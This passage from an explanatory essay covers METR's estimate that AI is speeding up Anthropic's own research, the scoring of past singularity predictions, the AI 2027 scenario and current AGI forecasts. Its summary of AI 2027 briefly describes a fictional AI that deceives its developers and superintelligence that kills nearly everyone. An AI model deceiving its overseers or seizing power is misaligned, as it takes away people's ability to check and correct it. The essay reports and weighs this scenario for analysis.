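The main published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's summary, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes this as roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Some press reports said twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a slightly different comparison.

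METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which cannot cover every doubtful choice in the analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

It also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, so the 1.9 and 1.4 figures are best quoted together. At the lower rate, a year brings about 17 months of earlier progress, which is still an acceleration but a much smaller one. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the lower figure could understate its progress.

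### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not contribute to Anthropic's speedup after October 2025. Anthropic kept adding compute, but steady growth would have helped both before and after that date, so it can't explain the difference.

METR tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. The 80% is the weakest of METR's main figures, because reasoning by elimination can miss a cause that nobody listed and because Anthropic redacted most of the argument for it.

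The 80% also applies only to the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, not to all of its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, of which AI contributed about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

AI provides most of this help by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". So the acceleration is not yet the process Good described, in which machines design their successors and leave people behind. But it shows that AI can speed up AI research considerably before it can do that research alone.

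METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted this analysis, so the finding can't settle the dispute over compute and labour in the growth models.

METR lists several other ways in which it could be wrong. A German reprint of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the full list. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also raise the first concern, about "messy" tasks that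 are harder to define and grade. The acceleration could be larger than it looks because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

### Whether METR contradicts Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. As of September, it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate of about two times.

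Much of the difference comes from timing. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it added data from newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR included three unreleased models, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October. When a trend has changed recently, a few new points at the end can change the slope substantially.

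The two findings may also concern different quantities. In April Anthropic wrote that it was well short of a sustained doubling "attributable" to AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 includes acceleration from every cause. If 80% of that acceleration is due to AI, as METR estimates, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which is still below two. But if the total is 3, the part due to AI is 2.6, so METR's range is consistent with either answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

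Anthropic's private view was also less reassuring than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called an overall speedup of more than two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

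Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was a misleading way to describe the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

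The assessment covers one company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and chose what to redact. Such a company might want investors, but not regulators, to hear that its research is speeding up. METR has an interest in keeping its access, and admitted that criticising the redactions could affect that access. These are reasons to want the same assessment at other companies, though they aren't evidence that the figures are wrong.

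### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, the average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

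There is good reason to distrust developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

When METR tried a similar study in late 2025, developers didn't want to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

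In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that an earlier survey of staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The same faults apply to the fourfold gain that engineers reported, and estimates of the strength of the research loop depend partly on that figure.

Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, asked what this implies about research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In his simplest model

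researcher's output = (code)^b × (everything else)^(1−b)

where b is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If b is one half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is no substitute at all for thinking and planning, researchers would have little use for extra code and would not have produced eight times as much of it. Kwa gets between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions.

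This estimate holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. AI often writes longer code for the same job, and people use it for things they would never have bothered to program by hand, such as an elaborate display of a project's dependencies. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same job, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2, though his overall guess is 2.5.

Research speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments still need chips. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall research speed grows with roughly the 0.55 power of researchers' productivity. By that formula, multiplying productivity by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. The employees' figure of 12 would make it almost four times as fast, which is more than the highest figure METR thinks likely. Either the employees are overestimating or chips hold research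 back more than Greenblatt's formula allows.

Kwa's estimate of 1.8 is close to the 1.7 that METR's guesses imply. The agreement modestly supports both, since they start from different data. But both sets of data come from Anthropic, and Kwa's estimate is for the spring while METR's guesses are for October.

### The case that there is no explosion

In September, before METR's assessment, Naam argued that the research loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. He also pointed to OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks, which he read as flat. If each model made research much faster by being a much better researcher, one would expect steady gains on those tasks. Help Net Security reported the same month that people still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour agent tasks that succeeded at OpenAI.

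These are better tests of research ability than a mathematics benchmark because they more closely resemble the research itself. But they come from a different company, so they don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. AI can also speed up research without being able to do whole projects, as long as it helps people with the parts that take most of their time. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which implies that it does not yet have one.

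Naam's critics can reply that outsiders see only the models that companies release. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. The forecaster Peter Wildeford drew the same conclusion. The reply is fair, but it bases the case for acceleration on models that nobody outside the companies can test.

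Even so, METR's estimate doesn't refute Naam's main claim. A company that has doubled its pace with the help of AI might still slow down if it stopped adding people and chips. To show that the loop sustains itself, METR would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of growth in other inputs, over several generations of models rather than from a single change in the trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the best public comparison of possible growth curves. Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It then tested how well each curve predicted later data, which is harder than fitting past data. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked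 its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. On the others, two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The two lines fit better than the hyperbola, but several other curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well, and Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

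The comparison is good evidence against the claim that the data already show a singularity, but it can't rule one out, because over six months a hyperbola still far from the date when it becomes infinite looks much like a straight line. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, so WeirdML may show what happens to abilities that companies are not trying to improve, although Epoch warns that the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

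Epoch found an acceleration that began with reasoning models in 2024, while METR found one that began in October 2025. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes some months before reasoning models arrived. If progress was slow in those months, part of METR's 1.9 figure could reflect the earlier acceleration. METR allows for this possibility in its caution about Anthropic's slow early progress. Alternatively, progress may have sped up twice in two years, which would be more worrying than either change alone. AI companies hold most of the data that could distinguish between these explanations.

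### Whether a model with fixed weights can improve itself

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, argue that a language model cannot improve itself, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that the model's abilities depend on.

The objection is correct about the individual model. A model can read notes and use the material it is given, but it doesn't become a better researcher by doing research, which is why Bostrom compared it to a recruit on the first day of the job. This is a serious objection to the idea that a chatbot could rewrite itself overnight.

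Recursive self-improvement requires only that a model help build its successor, which it can do even if its own weights are fixed. It can write training code, design and run experiments, and produce or select data for training the next model. In Good's argument, too, the machine designs a better machine and need not alter itself. People have similarly built machines that calculate far better than they do, though they cannot rewire their own brains.

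The objection that a finished model's weights are fixed fails if AI can improve by building successors. METR's assessment suggests that part of this loop already works. Anthropic's staff use current models to build the next ones, and progress has become faster. People still direct the process, so the models help to improve AI but don't yet do it alone. This separate limitation could disappear even if every finished model's weights stay fixed.

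Fixed weights do slow the loop, because each improvement has to wait for a training run, which takes time, chips and somebody's decision to start it. The unreleased models at Anthropic finished training only a month or two apart, so the wait may not be long, but it is much longer than the minutes or hours of some fictional takeoffs. Companies also have a chance to test each model before they use it to build the next one. Riemer and Peter's point helps describe where the loop runs, but it is a poor reason to think that a loop can't exist.

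### Mistaking acceleration for an explosion, and repeating old limits

In a preface to the German reprint of METR's summary, an editor, Patrick Wood, notes that METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times. Based on METR's report, he shortened his personal estimate of how long AI abilities take to double from 3.1 months to 3.0. But METR had been asked whether there was an acceleration, so the word would have been hard to avoid, and none of its figures correspond to a doubling every three months.

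A more careful version of this mistake is to treat a single change of pace as the start of a series. If Anthropic's pace has doubled once and stays there, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again every year, they will bring 4, 8 and 16 years of progress, or 28 in all. METR has measured one doubling, at one company, on well-specified tasks. Thezvi writes that an extrapolation he himself calls naive puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extends Anthropic's figures on research automation and gets Claude leading internal research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations may be right, but they assume that the last and most difficult parts of research will be automated as quickly as the first.

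METR sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further, because it found neither a clear bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns. Sceptics can rightly object that one doubling is not an explosion, but this doesn't show that there won't be a second doubling.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they cite limits that AI systems have already passed, such as METR's finding that AI slowed developers down. METR called the finding a snapshot of early-2025 systems in a particular setting, and within a year developers were refusing to do some of their tasks without AI. The trial is no longer evidence that AI makes programmers slower, though it still provides good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

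Statements from the companies go out of date even faster. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. By August its private estimate was just below a doubling. Anyone who quoted the April statement in November would have quoted Anthropic accurately but described the company as it was months earlier.

Experts can also underestimate AI progress. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Giving a date and a model for every stated limit guards against this error. For example, in October 2026, AI at Anthropic could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Researchers there already expected that to change, so anyone repeating the statement a year later should check it first.

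## Scoring earlier predictions by believers and sceptics

A dated prediction about AI can turn out right or wrong. People have made dated predictions about runaway machine progress for more than a century, and sceptics have made dated predictions of their own, so both sides now have a record.

### How to score a prediction

Before looking at the outcome, a scorer should write down exactly what was predicted, by when, and how confident the forecaster was. Someone who already knows the outcome will tend to read a vague sentence generously if a friend wrote it and strictly if an opponent did.

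A prediction's date has to be a calendar year, because the deadline in "within thirty years" moves each time somebody repeats it. In 1993 Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge named actual years to avoid a "relative-time ambiguity".

If the confidence is a number, the Brier score turns the result into a penalty:

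Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event didn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If it did happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.16. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Comparing forecasters requires averaging their scores over many forecasts.

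Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.21. If the same forecaster claims 95% to sound bold, the expected score worsens to 0.27.

A claim of inevitability without a date can't be given a Brier score if the event hasn't happened, because there is no day on which the outcome can be recorded as 0. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the futurist George Dvorsky is "absolutely convinced" that people will eventually build a superintelligence, perhaps in decades or perhaps in centuries, and adds that timelines don't really matter. Naam replies that it is "tremendously harder and further away" than the most enthusiastic proponents believe. Neither gives a deadline, but Naam's claim is easier to make testable, since one could list the enthusiasts'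 dates and wait for them to pass.

### The believers

The date of 2025 that Fisher and Severini give for Henry Adams was his fallback. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) divided history into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". To get 2025, Adams extended the mechanical phase by a century, to 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about 4.5 years, ending around 2025.

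Both years have passed without a line to infinity, but Adams did not commit himself to that outcome. He thought the limit might bring an indefinitely long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces. His prediction can hardly fail if either stagnation or near-omnipotence would satisfy it. He gave no probability, and he invited physicists to try other values if his did not fit the facts. Apart from the dates, his account is closer to a thought experiment than a forecast.

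Good committed himself further when he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but nobody built one. Because he put the chance above 50%, his score is worse than 0.25, but his exact score is unknown. It would be 0.30 if he meant 55% and 0.64 if he meant 80%. dkalish recalls computing pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s who similarly expected machines to do "anything a man can do" within a decade or two.

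Vinge made two predictions in the same paper. His abstract said "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023. In the text he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The first prediction is hard to score, because someone could argue that the chips of 2023 were "the means" and that only the right software was missing. The second is easier to score. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, so half of it has come true, and the other half has four years left.

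In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge stood by the window but called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a nuclear war before 2030 would void the forecast rather than refute it. If "surprised" means that he gave the window about 90%, he will score 0.81 if 2030 ends without a singularity and 0.01 if one arrives in time. He had expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming. In 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track, which removed one obstacle to his forecast, though cheap hardware alone doesn't produce a superhuman mind.

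Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 can't be scored yet. His prediction for 2029 also varies between interviews. In *Ray Kurzweil*, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicts that computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he predicts AGI, which he defines as matching an expert in every field at once, a much harder standard. He told Science Friday that he had worked out how much computing human abilities need and when it would become affordable, and that "we're right on that track". But the price of computing is an input to his forecast, so if it falls on schedule, that shows only that one of his premises was correct.

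A bet from 2002 is easier to score than any of the interviews. Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two put up $20,000 between them. They agreed on three judges, a two-hour interview with each candidate and the number of judges the machine has to fool, so neither can redefine the test later.

Kurzweil predicts that merging with AI will make people a million times smarter by 2045. No one can score this prediction until he says what a millionfold increase in intelligence means.

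Kurzweil claims that 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 were correct to within a year. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers judged 172 statements from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found about as many wrong as right. That is respectable for predictions ten years ahead, but far below 86%.

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 34 volunteers rated 105 of the same book's statements about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. They were told to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Even so, Slashdot reported that only 12% of the verdicts were "true" and another 12% "weakly true", against 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. His prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye was rejected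 by every volunteer who assessed it.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities in 1999, so his predictions for 2019 have no Brier score. Excluding undecided verdicts, about 26% were judged favourably. If he had given every prediction a probability of 86%, matching the confidence he now has in his record, he would have scored about 0.55. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. This is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't refute his 2029 prediction. That prediction rests on computing trends, which he has followed more successfully than headsets.

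A close fit to the past is no substitute for such a record, as the 1960 population formula showed.

### The sceptics

Theodore Modis has made more checkable predictions than most sceptics. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, found that 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere used the internet. He concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, wrote that the United States had reached its ceiling at 72%, that the European Union should not rise much above 67%, and that the rest of the world would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By his own figures, use outside America and Europe had more than doubled between the two papers, sooner than he had predicted significant growth there.

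About three-quarters of all people were online in 2025, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). That is above the 72% that people sometimes quote as a ceiling for the world. Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* reports from the same data that the share was 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union were online, about 5.2 billion of the other 7.4 billion people would be too. This is 70%, where Modis expected 33% a few years earlier.

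He was right that internet use would follow an S-curve, since the share of people online can't exceed 100%. But he set the ceiling too low, because he had fitted his curve mostly to people with desktop computers, before cheap smartphones arrived. He did concede that Africa, China and India would eventually add many users, so he was wrong mainly about how soon.

Modis made the same kind of mistake about chips. He reasoned that Moore's Law had about three generations left, so the number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold. The most recent processor he cited, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion. Ten years later, Apple's M1 Ultra had 114 billion, about 37 times as many, partly because it joined two chips together.

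Modis's best argument against the believers comes from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, where he revisited his own forecasts after twenty years. He calculated that an exponential trend would have brought "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. This is a fair test of the exponential trend if everyone agrees on what counts as a milestone. But Modis was judging his own forecasts, and someone who counts the gene-editing method CRISPR or the neural network design behind today's language models would reach a different verdict. For 2033 he suggests a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which is vague enough to cause the same disagreement.

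*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar failure in AI forecasting, in which analysts fitted a curve that showed progress levelling off soon, and the next model exceeded it. The essay accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. It recommends predicting when this will happen by studying what drives the trend, as an engineer can work out the top speed of a type of jet engine.

Panels of experts have also been too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked participants in a tournament whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI specialists gave this an average probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores. The forecasts therefore have Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and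 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts were of test results, and a panel that underestimates AI's progress on benchmarks may not underestimate its effect on the world. In the same tournament, the forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

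Some researchers have also moved towards the believers' view. TIME's article *Ray Kurzweil* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, once expected human-level AI to take much longer than Kurzweil did, but have since changed their minds. This shift is evidence of what well-informed people think, but no outcome has yet proved Kurzweil right.

Sceptics sometimes cite a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that experts' predicted dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a popular reason for thinking that experts have no special knowledge, but it doesn't show that their predictions are accurate.

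Sceptics' worst predictions have been about what language models would never do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT was passing this test by giving people the right answer. LeCun can reply that writing a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as understanding tables, and by then a model could have trained on the interview itself.

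Other claims were less precise. Alexander reminds Pinker of saying in 2023 that the AI systems of the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. He also reminds Pinker of doubting that AI would "improve exponentially". The first remark described existing systems, and later ones do not make that mistake. The second is harder to score because Pinker named no measure. Alexander also picked these examples to win an argument. A fair score for Pinker or Gary Marcus would need all their predictions, including those that came true.

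### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month.

In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By the end of 2026 its systems double the pace at which it improves its algorithms, and in January 2027 a new model triples it. China steals that model in February. In March OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. By September a further model does AI research better than any person and makes about a year of progress each week. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that this model is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to stop using it.

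The story has two endings. If the committee races on to stay ahead of China, superintelligent AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, the company builds systems that people can check, and a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power over a rich and peaceful world. Catastrophe in the story therefore depends on a choice, although very few people make it, and very late.

dkalish describes all this as what the authors "predict". The authors called it a scenario, and wrote that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the story's. The year 2027 was closer to their mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and the others' were later. The difference matters a great deal for scoring. A person can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still give it only a 20% chance.

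AI 2027 is easy to mistake for a prediction because its title names a year, its text is in the present tense, and each month has exact numbers. Its authors also supported the story with forecasts, which dkalish quotes them as basing heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warned that their uncertainty increased substantially after 2026. A fair assessment scores the story by how closely events follow it, and the authors by the probabilities they gave. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the story will have been wrong, but an author who gave that event a 40% chance will have a Brier score of only 0.16, where 0 is best.

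In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the first year of their own story. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the story, while the less numerical predictions were mostly on schedule. For example, they had expected the best AI agents to solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of 2025, but the real figure was about 75%. If progress stayed at 65% of the story's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, which would be about March 2028 instead of March 2027.

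People who grade their own predictions may be too generous, but these grades were unflattering, and anyone can check the benchmark scores. Progress in the year since then may have been closer to the scenario. METR's estimates imply that by October 2026 AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, and the scenario has a doubling by the end of that year. The two figures measure different things, because the scenario counts only algorithmic progress.

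Outside critics have concentrated on the model behind AI 2027's dates. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The starting point, the best-measured number in the calculation, therefore has almost no influence on the date. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted the historical data badly.

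Lifland accepted several of the corrections but defended the curve's shape. An AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a sound reason to expect a speed-up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less, and the predicted date depends on those details.

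In his debate with Lifland, Kapoor focused his criticism on the world outside the company. AI has a "jagged frontier", very good at some work and poor at other work that looks no harder, and he expected people to keep jobs checking what it does. Lifland thought this role would be brief because AI would become better at checking too. In the story, the US and Chinese governments also set up special economic zones to remove the obstacles that Kapoor expects to slow AI down. This answers his criticism only if governments would really do so, which a scenario can't establish.

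At the end of 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later. Critics took this as a retreat. In April 2026, after faster progress than they had expected, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their predicted dates earlier by about a year and a half. Forecasters ought to change their numbers when the evidence changes, and they can address suspicion about the changes by recording each version with its date and scoring them all.

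### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts of advanced AI span more than twenty years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives the AI Futures dates. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit forecasts, had two questions about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

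| Source | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, Kokotajlo | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company | None | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures, Lifland | The same | None | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long, hostile Turing test and hard tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
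| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

Much of the spread comes from the middle columns. A company could automate its coding in 2028 and still have no system that outperforms a very good lawyer, teacher and therapist. The harder Metaculus question includes assembling a model car, which makes it partly a question about robots, so an AI system could transform research without satisfying it. None of these events is a singularity, and only the AI Futures question is mainly about the work that would set off an intelligence explosion.

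Forecasters' median date for AGI is earlier when they assume that it will arrive by 2100. The institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster who gives that event an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

AI Futures and the panel still partly disagree. AI Futures expects automated coding to speed up everything that follows, so it would not expect to wait another twenty years for the panel's version of AGI. The records above don't settle the disagreement, because the panel's experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks and *AI 2027* overestimated progress in its first year.

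### What wording and selection do to the answers

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. They asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and the two events should therefore come at nearly the same time.

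Journalists can therefore cite the same survey to report either that AI researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s or that they expect it in the next century.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can ask people for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or give them a year and ask for the chance that it happens by then. Grace and her colleagues have found that the second form produces later dates. Their surveys sensibly combine the two, but readers can't see the difference from a headline that mentions only one date.

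Opinions can also change quickly. When the same group surveyed researchers in 2022, the 50% date for tasks was 2060. A year later, it was 2047. A date that can move thirteen years in a single year reflects current opinion and is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the exact decade.

Selection bias is harder to correct because nobody knows what the missing people would have said. About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Fisher and Severini raised the same worry about the surveys Bostrom used. People who think about AGI every day may be more likely to respond than those who find the question silly. Self-selection is even stronger among the staff of AI Futures, since few people would spend years forecasting an intelligence explosion they thought was a century away. Sceptics select themselves too, because a critic who has built a reputation on AI's failures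 has reasons to keep finding them.

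## Recognising a fatalist argument

Forecasters who disagree by twenty years about when AGI will arrive can still agree that preparing makes sense. A fatalist concludes from a prediction that preparing is pointless. A Greek philosopher identified the mistake in this reasoning more than two thousand years ago.

### The idle argument

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (1942 translation), reports a piece of reasoning that philosophers called the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. It concerns a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor:

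1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero noticed that a fatalist argument doesn't need the word "fate". Someone can start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity, and still conclude that there is no point in calling a doctor. In the modern version, people usually argue that either superintelligence is coming or it isn't, so there is no point in regulating AI. If this reasoning worked, it would make every action pointless, including wearing a seat belt, so it can't be a reason to give up on regulating AI in particular.

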